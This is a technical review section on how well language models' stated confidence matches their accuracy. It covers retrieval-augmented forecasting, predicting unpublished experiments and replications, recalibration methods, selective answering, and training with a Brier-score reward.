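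A web search can reveal the outcome of a past event, so *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the live web with a frozen archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. It tested nine open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 216 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, split almost evenly between the two outcomes. For each question, the search tool returned only posts and comments written before a cutoff at least a day before the market closed.

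Each model made "zero-shot" forecasts, in which it saw the question but no documents. It also made forecasts as a retrieval agent, which searched the archive, read the posts, noted what evidence was missing and searched again, usually for up to three rounds. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Model | Accuracy, zero-shot → retrieval | Brier score, zero-shot → retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% → 72.8% | 0.234 → 0.179 |
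| Gemma-3-27B | 70.5% → 71.1% | 0.214 → 0.184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% → 60.0% | 0.250 → 0.230 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.1% → 56.5% | 0.375 → 0.292 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.7% → 51.2% | 0.256 → 0.318 |

Retrieval improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, which only three models beat without documents and six beat with them.

Llama-3.1-8B shows the reverse of the example at the start of this section. Its accuracy fell by six points, but its Brier score improved because it became less confident in its wrong forecasts. A forecast that gives the wrong outcome 95% adds 0.90 to the total, while one that gives it 55% adds 0.30. Ye and colleagues describe this as better calibration, which is plausible, but they report no ECE or reliability curve to confirm it.

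The choice of questions probably exaggerates the benefit of retrieval. An automated check kept only questions for which the Reddit archive held strong evidence, and it scored evidence by whether it supported the actual outcome. This favours questions on which Reddit posts supported the correct answer, which a forecaster can't select for before the outcome is known.

Even so, retrieval made forecasts worse on some subjects. Across eight models, Ye and colleagues counted how often retrieval corrected a wrong forecast and how often it spoiled a right one. Corrections outnumbered spoiled forecasts by 16 for sports and 12 for awards, but for entertainment, spoiled forecasts outnumbered corrections by 31. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one on a Billboard chart, and nearly all of them resolved no. The models stayed close to the low base rate of yes outcomes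 without documents, but when given documents, they treated fans' enthusiastic posts as evidence for yes.

For any forecaster that searches for news about a possible event, the amount of discussion reflects how interesting the event would be, not how likely it is. People write more about a song that might reach number one, for example, than about the many that won't.

### Rare subjects and outdated pages

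Retrieval should help most with obscure facts, because a document is less likely to replace an answer the model already had right. Older studies support this for accuracy. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that retrieval greatly improved results on PopQA, enough for a model with 1.3 billion parameters to match the much larger GPT-3. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) found that retrieval helped GPT-3.5 with rare facts but made its answers about popular subjects less accurate.

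Neither result shows how calibration changes. Few, if any, published studies seem to measure calibration with retrieval separately for popular and obscure entities, so the effect of rarity has to be inferred from experiments that vary the documents.

Those experiments suggest that much depends on how often the search finds a helpful document. Obscure subjects have fewer pages, and a search for a minor official may return only pages about the official's town or about somebody with the same name. Assume that a model gives 85% confidence whatever it finds, and gets 90% of answers right with a helpful document and 20% without one:

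| Subjects | Searches that find a helpful document | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 95% | 86.5% | −1.5 |
| Obscure | 60% | 62% | +23 |

The model looks well calibrated on famous subjects only because its searches rarely fail there. Its overconfidence on obscure subjects would disappear if it lowered its confidence to 20% whenever no document answered the question.

If a fact has changed since the training cutoff, an old page may repeat the outdated answer that the model learned in training. This agreement does not necessarily confirm the answer, because the page and the training data may both draw on the same reports from before the change. Confidence in the answer should therefore still fall with the time since the cutoff, unless a recent page gives the same answer.

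A tester can measure these effects by asking each question with no documents, with a helpful document, with related but unhelpful ones, and with an outdated page, using both popular and obscure subjects. Comparing accuracy with average confidence in each condition would show whether the model's confidence drops when a search fails. A final run with ordinary search results would show how often each condition occurs in practice.

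## Predicting unpublished experiments and replications

When an experiment is finished but unpublished, a model can't recall the result or find it by searching, so it has to base its forecast on the experiment's design and background knowledge of the field. Testers often don't have to wait long for the answer, because the result already exists and will appear in the paper.

Results so far are mixed. On 405 experiments in the natural sciences, models got about 20% of their predictions right whatever confidence they stated. In economics, recent models gave 80% intervals for the size of an effect, and between 75% and 83% of those intervals contained the reported effect.

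### Keeping the result out of the model

Researchers often post a preprint months before their paper is published, or present the finding at a conference. The tester should therefore compare the model's training cutoff with the date when the result first appeared anywhere, rather than with the paper's publication date.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, started from pre-registrations, the public plans that researchers file before a study, and looked for papers whose results first appeared in 2026. Vivalt searched companion papers, conference programmes, authors' websites and news reports for earlier disclosures, and excluded the whole paper if even one result had come out early. The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none from the 39 papers that passed, but reported some from papers already excluded. Such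 reports can catch some leaks but can't rule them out.

Two language models wrote 14,103 questions from the pre-registrations without seeing the papers. Screening left only the 1,459 questions, from 36 papers, that matched a reported result closely enough for the main analysis. The test therefore covers only outcomes that researchers reported in a comparable form, and these may be easier to predict than the rest.

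The tester must also decide what to ask for. The tester can show the model a real abstract and a version with an altered result, and see which it picks. This is easy to score, but the model never has to produce the outcome itself, and the altered text may contain clues. Asking for the size of an effect is harder, but the model can also give a range, which allows a direct test of calibration.

### SciPredict: 405 experiments in the natural sciences

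*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses 405 prediction tasks that experts wrote from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after 31 March 2025. Each task describes an experiment and its measurements, then asks for the outcome. About 40% are multiple choice, 32% need an answer in words, and 28% need a number that falls within a range set by experts. Fifteen models answered without web search. A separate group of experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields.

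The models got between 14% and 26% right, and the experts about 20%. Some of that is luck, because random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would get 10% to 13% of the whole test right if each had one right option among three or four. Some may have several right options, which would lower this figure. Experts got 9% right in chemistry, 23% in biology and 26% in physics.

Models and experts also rated each task from 1 to 5 on their confidence in the answer, the task's difficulty, and its "feasibility", meaning how well someone could predict the outcome without running the experiment. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever their confidence or feasibility rating. The experts were right on about 5% of the tasks they rated impossible to predict and about 80% of those they rated very feasible. Their overall accuracy was about 20%, so they can have rated at most about a fifth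 of the tasks very feasible.

In the terms used here, this is a difference in discrimination, though Sehwag and colleagues call it a difference in calibration. A rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so it can't be too high or too low. Ratings with no link to accuracy still can't help a scientist decide which predictions to trust.

The experts' ratings also predicted the models' accuracy, which was higher on tasks that experts had rated feasible than on those they had rated difficult. The task descriptions therefore contained usable signs of predictability that the models' own ratings did not reflect. This is good evidence that the models lacked relevant knowledge and also failed to detect the gaps.

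Giving the models extra information did not fix their ratings. Background notes written by experts raised accuracy by about 3 points on average but hardly changed the models' stated confidence. Most models became less accurate when they wrote their own background notes first. An automated judge found unjustified certainty in about 44% of wrong answers.

Leakage can't explain the low scores, because the few papers that may have circulated as preprints before the models' cutoffs would have raised accuracy. A more important limitation is that the test used only stated ratings, so it may have missed a better signal in the models. The newest models tested also date from late 2025.

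### Choosing between two results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduces BrainBench, a neuroscience test that uses the probabilities models assign to text. Each question pairs an abstract from a recent issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version that describes the same study but reports a different result.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) explains how the tester can determine the model's choice without asking it anything. The tester calculates the perplexity of each version, a measure of how improbable the text is according to the model, and counts the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The difference in perplexity serves as the model's confidence. If one version has a perplexity of 1.459 and the other 2.173, the model's choice is the first, with a confidence of 0.714.

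Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that the models averaged 81% accuracy and neuroscientists 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained further on neuroscience papers reached 86%. The models were more often right when the difference in perplexity between the two options was large, so their confidence helped distinguish right choices from wrong ones. Like SciPredict's ratings, though, a perplexity difference isn't a probability, so this finding doesn't establish calibration.

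*Beyond Human-Like Processing* found that models trained on backwards text also did well on BrainBench, and concluded that language models learn patterns in any kind of input, whether or not people would process it that way. A forecast can be good without humanlike reasoning, so the finding doesn't invalidate BrainBench. But it leaves open how much of the score comes from patterns linking methods to results, and how much from slight oddities in the altered abstracts.

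In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models read two ideas for improving an AI system and predicted which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Unmodified models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than random guessing, even with a tool that retrieved related papers. The paper attributes this to how testers elicited the models' abilities, not to a lack of ability. It also tests its own system on unpublished projects.

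Later work supports the view that specific experience helps. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to compare research ideas matched or beat much larger general models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments from nine research settings. Giving a model lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the outcomes by 0.27. Across 13 models, adding such knowledge could help more than switching models or allowing more reasoning. These gains are in choosing or ranking ideas, so they don't show whether the models' confidence was justified.

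### The right order but the wrong size

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects. For example, people might read one of several messages about vaccines and then say whether they intend to get vaccinated. GPT-4 simulated the responses of many invented participants, and the predicted effect was the difference between its average responses to two messages.

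The predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as pooled forecasts from people. An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorized results can't explain it.

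But the predicted effects were too large. In a commentary on the study, Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, puts them at around twice the real size. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a report in the German newspaper taz.

A high correlation is compatible with this error because correlation ignores scale. If four treatments raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every prediction is twice as large as it should be. If predictions are right on average, then

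mean squared error = sₚ² + sₐ² − 2r · sₚ · sₐ

where sₚ and sₐ are the standard deviations of the predicted and actual effects and r is their correlation. The table applies this to a correlation of 0.85, with errors as a share of the variance of the actual effects:

| Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Spread twice as wide as the actual effects | 1.60 |
| The average effect every time | 1.00 |
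| The first set of predictions, halved | 0.30 |
| The first set, multiplied by 0.425 | 0.28 |

Predictions that are twice as large as the actual effects can therefore be worse than predicting the average effect for every treatment, even with a correlation of 0.85. Halving them removes most of the error. The best multiplier is slightly below one half because, with an imperfect correlation, even predictions with the right spread are a little too extreme.

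Overestimating effect sizes also makes probabilities overconfident. If an experiment's true effect is 1.4 times the standard error of its estimate, the experiment has about a 29% chance of a statistically significant result. A forecaster who believes the effect is twice as large would put that chance at 80%.

Models can also underestimate effects. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test in which GPT-4o mini predicted how often people would click on different headlines for the same story. The differences it predicted were only 39% as large as the actual ones, so doubling them would have made them more accurate.

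GPT-4's forecasts correlated less strongly with the results in a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though its correlations were still comparable to those of pooled experts. Not every model of the time forecast as well as GPT-4. In Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), *Can large language models help predict results*, forecasts for one large experiment had a correlation with the results of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

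### Intervals from newer models

Vivalt asked six newer models directly for the size of each effect instead of having them simulate participants. Most of the studies were randomized trials of economic interventions. Effects are in standard deviations of the outcome, so an effect of 0.1 moves the average by a tenth of the typical spread between people. All the models in the table forecast the same 862 results, from 21 papers released since May 2026:

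| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39% lower than the error from always predicting the average effect. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable, because a trial with a limited number of participants gives only an estimate of the true effect. On questions with a known standard error, this sampling noise made up about 39% of Astra's squared error.

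The models also overestimated effects much less than GPT-4 did. A line fitted to forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 for Astra and Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Fable 5, an Anthropic model. A slope of 1 means that reported effects rise one for one with the forecasts, and forecasts twice as large as the reported effects give a slope of about 0.5. The improvement could come from better models, from asking for the effect directly, or from the different kind of experiment.

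Each model also gave a range that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five models, 74.7% to 82.9% of the results fell inside the range, and chance could explain the differences from 80%. For GPT-5.1, which had the oldest training cutoff, only 65.3% did, significantly below 80%. Wider ranges also went with larger errors, so a range's width gave some indication of how hard the result was to predict.

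That is much better than the flat ratings in SciPredict, but the ranges had an advantage because they had to cover sampling noise as well as uncertainty about the true effect, and a model can estimate sampling noise from the planned number of participants. A model that couldn't predict which small trials would work could still give them wider ranges and make larger errors on them. The test covers only 21 to 36 papers, depending on the model, and results from the same paper aren't independent, so it could easily miss an error of a few points.

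### Why the scores disagree

Much of the disagreement in accuracy comes from the form of the answer:

| Test | Answer required | Score from guessing | Models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | One of two abstracts | 50% | 81% |
| Pairs of AI research ideas | One of two ideas | 50% | About 50% without special training |
| SciPredict | An option, words or a number | About 10–13% | 14–26% |

Sehwag and colleagues tested this by removing the options from their multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the same experiments fell in nearly every model family. Models did worst when they had to give a number.

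How well a model predicts results also depends on the subject. GPT-4 did best on experiments in which people read a text and answered questions about it, and its training data contain a vast amount of writing about how people react to texts. Little of that writing helps predict the yield of a new chemical reaction. Accuracy can also vary with the type of effect. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

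Base rates can make a weak forecaster look good. Few of the effects in Vivalt's data were harmful, so a forecaster who always predicted a benefit would usually get the direction right. Effect sizes also affect scores. GPT-5.1's squared error was 0.040 on papers released since January 2026 and 0.030 on those released since May, but the error from always predicting zero also fell, from 0.086 to 0.040, because the later papers reported smaller effects. Comparing Astra's 0.021 with GPT-5.1's score on the full set would therefore overstate the progress between the two models.

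Leakage is most likely in tests on published studies. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, proposed a method for predicting the results of field experiments, which study people's behaviour outside the laboratory. *The AI interviewer* reports that the method was about 78% accurate on 276 experiments. Those experiments were already published, so some of the right answers may have come from the model's training data. Ashokkumar and colleagues' result for unpublished studies is much stronger evidence of forecasting.

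These differences explain the accuracy scores better than they explain the confidence results. Confidence was useful when it came from the probability a model assigned to a text or from a numerical range, but useless when models rated it from 1 to 5. Nobody has compared these methods on the same experiments, so how confidence was measured could explain much of the difference between SciPredict and the other tests.

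### Forecasting replications

A replication repeats a published study with new participants. Researchers usually count it as successful if the effect is statistically significant again and in the same direction. A forecaster therefore has a clear yes-or-no question about a result that doesn't exist yet, along with a detailed description of the study.

Any model needs to beat a simple statistical formula. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) predicted replication from only the original study's p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect). A p-value of 0.05 means that the estimate is about two standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, a replication of the same size would succeed half the time. But such estimates are usually too high, because lucky samples are more likely to reach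 significance. Vu and Faridani therefore estimated how true effects are distributed in each field, worked out which of them could plausibly have produced the observed p-value, and averaged their chances of successful replication. For a p-value of 0.05, the average chance was 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in a set of social science experiments.

They then compared the formula, adjusted for the replications' actual sample sizes, with prediction markets in which researchers had bet on 70 replications. The Brier scores were:

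| Method | Economics | Psychology | Social science | Average of the three fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.190 | 0.220 |
| Formula | 0.188 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.216 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so neither method was much use in psychology. With 70 studies, the overall difference is too small to show which method is better. The markets seemed too optimistic about success, although the evidence was marginal (p = 0.084). The formula's probabilities fitted the outcomes well.

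Language models have not yet been tested in a comparable way. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had four models simulate the participants of 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best model, Mistral 7B, had an F1 score of 77%, and GPT-4o had 67%. These scores are hard to judge without a baseline. If F1 counts successful replications, calling all 14 studies replicable would score 78%. If it counts failures, calling all 14 non-replicable would score 53%, and Mistral's 77% would mean that it caught all five failures and wrongly flagged three successes. It would then have classified 11 studies correctly, only two more than if it had always predicted success.

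SCORE, a US defence research programme, paid for many replications in the social and behavioural sciences. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) trained algorithmic traders on 402 replication outcomes, 89 of them from SCORE. The traders then joined people in markets on 30 further SCORE replications. SCORE hadn't published those results yet, so nobody could look them up. This protects well against leakage, but 30 outcomes, five from each of six fields, are too few to measure calibration.

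*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) also used SCORE papers, but it tested language models on reanalysing the original data rather than predicting results from new data. The models reached the published conclusion for 80% of studies but recovered the effect size for only 24%. A model that can repeat an analysis may still be unable to predict whether the finding will replicate in a new sample.

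The SCORE outcomes are now public, and the results of the older replication projects have been online for years, so a current model may have seen them all. A useful test would need replications that are still under way. The tester should ask the model for a probability of success with and without the original study's p-value, then compare its Brier scores with those of the base rate, Vu and Faridani's formula and, where one exists, a prediction market. If the model beats the base rate only when it sees the p-value, and never beats the formula, its confidence adds nothing to the formula.

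## Correcting confidence or declining to answer

If a model is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, its operator can adjust the confidence figures, withhold the least certain answers or train the model differently. Adjustment works if the operator has outcomes for similar questions. Withholding works if some signal separates right answers from wrong ones and the model gets enough answers right to begin with. Training works if what the model learns about its own reliability carries over to other kinds of question, which so far has happened only in part.

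### Adjusting the figures with a fitted rule

Recalibration converts a model's confidence into a new figure, using a rule fitted to questions with known outcomes. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for classifiers in 2017, has a single parameter, T. For one probability p, it divides the log-odds:

new log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

This is the earlier correction for hedged forecasts with a = 1/T, so a T above 1 pulls the figure towards 50%. Platt scaling also adds a shift:

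new log-odds = A · s + B

Here s is the model's original score, either the log-odds or the probability. The tester chooses the A and B that make the observed outcomes most probable. A negative B lowers every adjusted probability.

Suppose a tester fits a temperature to the familiar questions in this table and then applies it to the rare ones:

| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points | Confidence at T = 2 | Remaining gap |
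|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 75% | +15 | 75% | 0 |
| Familiar | 80% | 67% | +13 | 67% | 0 |
| Rare | 90% | 50% | +40 | 75% | +25 |
| Rare | 80% | 40% | +40 | 67% | +27 |

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which corrects the familiar questions exactly but leaves most of the overconfidence on the rare ones. No other temperature would correct the rare questions, because even a very high one only lowers confidence to 50%, and confidence in some of those answers should be 40%. Platt scaling fitted to the rare questions would correct them by taking the square root of the odds and then dividing the result by three. That rule would make the model underconfident by 25 points or more on the familiar questions.

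A correction fitted on familiar questions can increase the calibration error on rare ones. If a model is right 90% of the time on familiar questions when it states 80% confidence, the correction raises 80% to 90%. If it is right only 60% of the time on rare questions at the same stated confidence, the correction widens the gap on those questions from 20 points to 30.

Fitting separate rules for different groups of questions, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids the conflict but requires outcomes from every group. Temperature and Platt scaling also normally keep answers in the same order of confidence, so they don't change AUROC.

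### A calibrator that reads the question

Dai and colleagues built a Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a language model with about 1 billion parameters whose correction can vary with the subject of the question. It takes a forecasting question and a larger model's forecast as input and outputs a distribution over the event's possible probabilities. This output is based on the Beta distribution, which has parameters α and β and a mean of α/(α + β). The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread measures uncertainty.

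The calibrator can't learn how wide the distribution should be from outcomes alone. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, so they fit any single outcome equally well, even though the second is much wider. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts. For Metaculus questions they used the spread of individual forecasts, and for Polymarket questions they used the spread of the market price over time.

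They trained it on 7,824 questions from the two sites and tested it on 1,614 later ones, then on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) for two models. Isotonic regression corrects forecasts using a step function that never reverses the order of two forecasts.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, original sites | Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | Qwen3-8B, original sites | Qwen3-8B, Kalshi |
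|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.094 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.152 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.061 |

On the original sites, isotonic regression did about as well as the calibrator. On Kalshi, both standard corrections did worse than no correction, while the calibrator still helped. A probable reason is that 83% of the test questions on the original sites resolved no, so a rule fitted to similar questions lowers forecasts. Yes outcomes seem to have been much more common on Kalshi, where corrected forecasts were on the right side of 50% only 60% of the time, compared with about 82% on the original sites.

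Forecasting the 17% base rate for every question on the original sites would give a Brier score of about 0.141. The calibrator improved Qwen3-8B's score from 0.185 to 0.137, so most of the gain could come from learning that events usually don't happen. Claude Sonnet 4's score improved from 0.146 to 0.125 and its AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742, so the calibrator added some information about individual questions.

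Adding human forecasts to the training consistently improved AUROC, but the changes in ECE were within the variation between training runs, so the better calibration came mainly from learning from outcomes. The Kalshi test covered a different mix of subjects, with more than half of its questions about finance, while most of the training questions were about politics. The questions in both sets attract forecasters or traders, so the result may not extend to obscure events.

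### Declining the least certain answers

A system that declines some questions can only choose among the answers the model already has. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, recommend checking what this allows before comparing confidence measures. If a model gets a share p of all questions right and the system answers a share c of them, then

accuracy on answered questions ≤ p / c

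or 100% if p/c is larger than 1. A model that gets 4% of rare questions right can't exceed 40% accuracy on the tenth it answers, even if its confidence ranks them perfectly. Recalibration can't raise this limit. Only better answers can.

If the limit allows the target, the operator still needs a confidence threshold, which split-conformal filtering sets using a separate calibration set. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) applies this method to models that recommend films, toys and local businesses. It counts a recommendation as fabricated if the item isn't in the shop's or site's catalogue. To keep at least 90% of real items when the calibration set contains 99 of them, the method sets the threshold at the model's 90th-highest confidence among those 99. A new real item is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has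 at least a 90% chance of reaching the threshold.

This argument depends on the new items resembling the calibration items. If the new items are rarer and the model gives rare real items lower confidence, the filter will discard more than 10% of the real ones. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many fabrications remain. If half the recommendations are fabricated and 90% of both real and fabricated items reach the threshold, half the remaining list is still fabricated. If only 40% of the fabrications reach it, that share falls to 31%.

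Ravikumar found almost no such fall. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large, each gave ten recommendations to about 300 users per catalogue. The models invented 1% to 3% of the films they recommended and 49% to 61% of the toys. Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% across all 12 combinations of model and catalogue, while the share of recommended items that were real ranged from 39% to 99%.

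The mismatch was worse for users whose next purchase was a less popular toy. Only 28% of the items Mistral recommended to them were real, compared with 52% for other users. Its confidence was essentially the same for both groups, so ECE was 0.59 for these users and 0.34 for the others. This comparison groups users by what they bought next, not by the popularity of the recommended items, so it measures the effect of rarity only indirectly.

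Across 48 filter settings, the share of fabrications fell by a median of 0.02 percentage points and by at most 1.65. It rose in 18 settings. An automated judge decided whether each item was in the catalogue, and it disagreed with a human on 22% of the toys. Random errors at that rate could shrink the measured effect by almost half, but even after correcting for such errors, the largest reduction for toys would be only about 3 points.

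Ravikumar suggests that the models' stated confidence reflected the quality of a recommendation rather than whether the item was in the catalogue. A prompt that emphasized the catalogue of local businesses lowered Llama's fabrication rate from 12.9% to 1.5%, far more than any filter did. The same prompt also made Claude's recommendations more accurate, but its confidence fell from 67% to 53%, which made it more underconfident.

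### A signal from outside the model

Jiang and colleagues found that a retriever, a program that compares a patient's findings with curated profiles of 8,553 diseases, diagnosed ultra-rare diseases much more accurately than small language models. They gave models the recorded findings of 2,000 patients, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for the most likely diseases. Eight small open models ranked the right disease first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, while the retriever did so in 25.6%.

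The gap between the retriever's two highest scores determined which cases the retriever-based system answered. On the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the largest gaps, it was right 74% to 83% of the time. The small models, whose own confidence determined which cases they answered, were right 2% to 18% of the time. But many of their confidence figures were tied, so not all of them answered exactly a tenth of the cases. When seven of the models did answer exactly a tenth, with ties broken in their favour, they were right about 3% to 28% of the time.

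Much of this advantage comes from the retriever-based system's better answers. The small models got so few cases right that no confidence signal could have raised their accuracy on a tenth of cases above 46%. The advantage nearly disappeared against three configurations of the much larger DeepSeek-V4 models, which ranked the right disease first in 16% to 22% of cases. On the tenth of cases selected by their own confidence, these models were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 76% to 77% for the retriever-based system. An outside signal is therefore most useful when the model's own answers are rarely right.

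The retriever's accuracy is also uncertain because the patient records and disease profiles often drew on the same publications. Jiang and colleagues had already removed profile entries supported only by the patient's own publication. When they also removed entries supported by both that publication and others, the retriever's accuracy fell to 5.2% overall and 12.3% on the selected tenth. This stricter test probably removes too much, since the retriever reached 23% on patients from three independent collections. But accuracy in those collections ranged from 0% to 54%, so a hospital couldn't rely on the 74% to 83% figure.

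With the same retriever, answering only the tenth of cases with the highest top scores gave 46% accuracy, while answering the tenth with the largest gaps between the top two scores gave 81%. A patient with many recorded findings gets high scores for many diseases, and subtracting one score from another removes that shared increase. The subtraction can also remove evidence about whether any candidate fits. In a test of scientific abstracts, the gap was a better indicator than the highest score of whether the top result was right, but a worse indicator of whether the collection contained a relevant abstract.

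Even a good signal needs a threshold that holds for new cases. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy on a tenth of cases would take records from about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases. When they calibrated a threshold and tested it on new patients, the error rate exceeded the limit the threshold was meant to guarantee in 13% to 23% of trials, and in up to 44% when the test patients had diseases missing from the calibration data.

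### Training a model to give honest probabilities

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers rewards every right answer equally, whatever the model's confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

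p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

If p is the chance of being right and q is the stated confidence, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest when q equals p. For a model with a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.09 for stating 30% and −0.27 for stating 90%. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

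Without the reward for correctness, the Brier penalty alone would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The penalty must also have an upper limit. If a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, replaced the Brier penalty in this formula, such an answer would earn more on average than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

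| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six unseen sets | ECE on six unseen sets | AUROC on six unseen sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a separate model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

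The gain partly carried over to the unseen sets, where the new reward roughly halved ECE and improved discrimination, while the ordinary reward made both worse. But an ECE of 0.21 is still large, seven times the figure for HotpotQA, so a tester who checked only questions like those in training would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

Prompting improved calibration much less than changing the reward did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered ECE on the unseen sets from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.26 even without this analysis.

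The six unseen sets also don't cover every kind of unfamiliar question, since none has questions about future events. Two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, test recall of facts without documents, but an average that includes school arithmetic is a poor measure of performance on obscure facts.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on the same reward to train models to reason about a distribution of answers. Dai and colleagues provide more direct evidence on whether such training carries over to future events. They tested two models trained on forecasting outcomes. OpenForecaster-8B, whose reward combined accuracy and the Brier score, had a lower ECE than the original Qwen3-8B on both the original sites (0.084 against 0.164) and Kalshi (0.093 against 0.116).

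Future-as-a-label-32B, trained with a logarithmic score on questions written from news articles, had a lower ECE than the original Qwen3-32B on the original sites (0.046 against 0.111) but a higher one on Kalshi (0.159 against 0.097). A proper scoring rule rewards calibrated probabilities on the training questions, but it can't ensure calibration on questions with a different base rate.

### Which signal to trust

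An operator with a few hundred scored questions of the relevant kind can work through these steps:

1. Divide the model's accuracy on those questions by the share the system must answer. If the result is below the required accuracy, use a stronger model or add retrieval, because no confidence signal will be enough.
2. Calculate AUROC for each available signal on those questions alone. If every signal is near 0.5, don't filter. Give each answer a confidence equal to the average accuracy on such questions.
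3. If a signal has a useful AUROC but the wrong average level, fit Platt scaling to half the questions and check it on the other half.
4. Choose a threshold for declining, and test it again when the mix of questions changes.

Without such a sample, the choice depends on why the question is unfamiliar:

| Question | Signal to use first | If it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | A retrieved document that states the answer | Assume low accuracy, even if repeated answers agree |
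| Unrecognized name | A search for the name | Reply that the name is unfamiliar, not that it is invented |
| Fact that may have changed | A recent, dated source | Multiply confidence at the cutoff by the chance of no change since |
| Future event with an active market | The market price | Use the base rate of similar events |
| Future event without a market | The base rate, adjusted by a model with a good record on similar questions | Give a wide range of probabilities |
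| Unpublished experiment | A numerical range from a model tested in the same field | Use typical effect sizes in that field |

Declining to answer makes most sense for questions about existing facts, because a person can look up the answer. A system that withheld every forecast near 50% for future events would discard some of the forecasts that best express its uncertainty.
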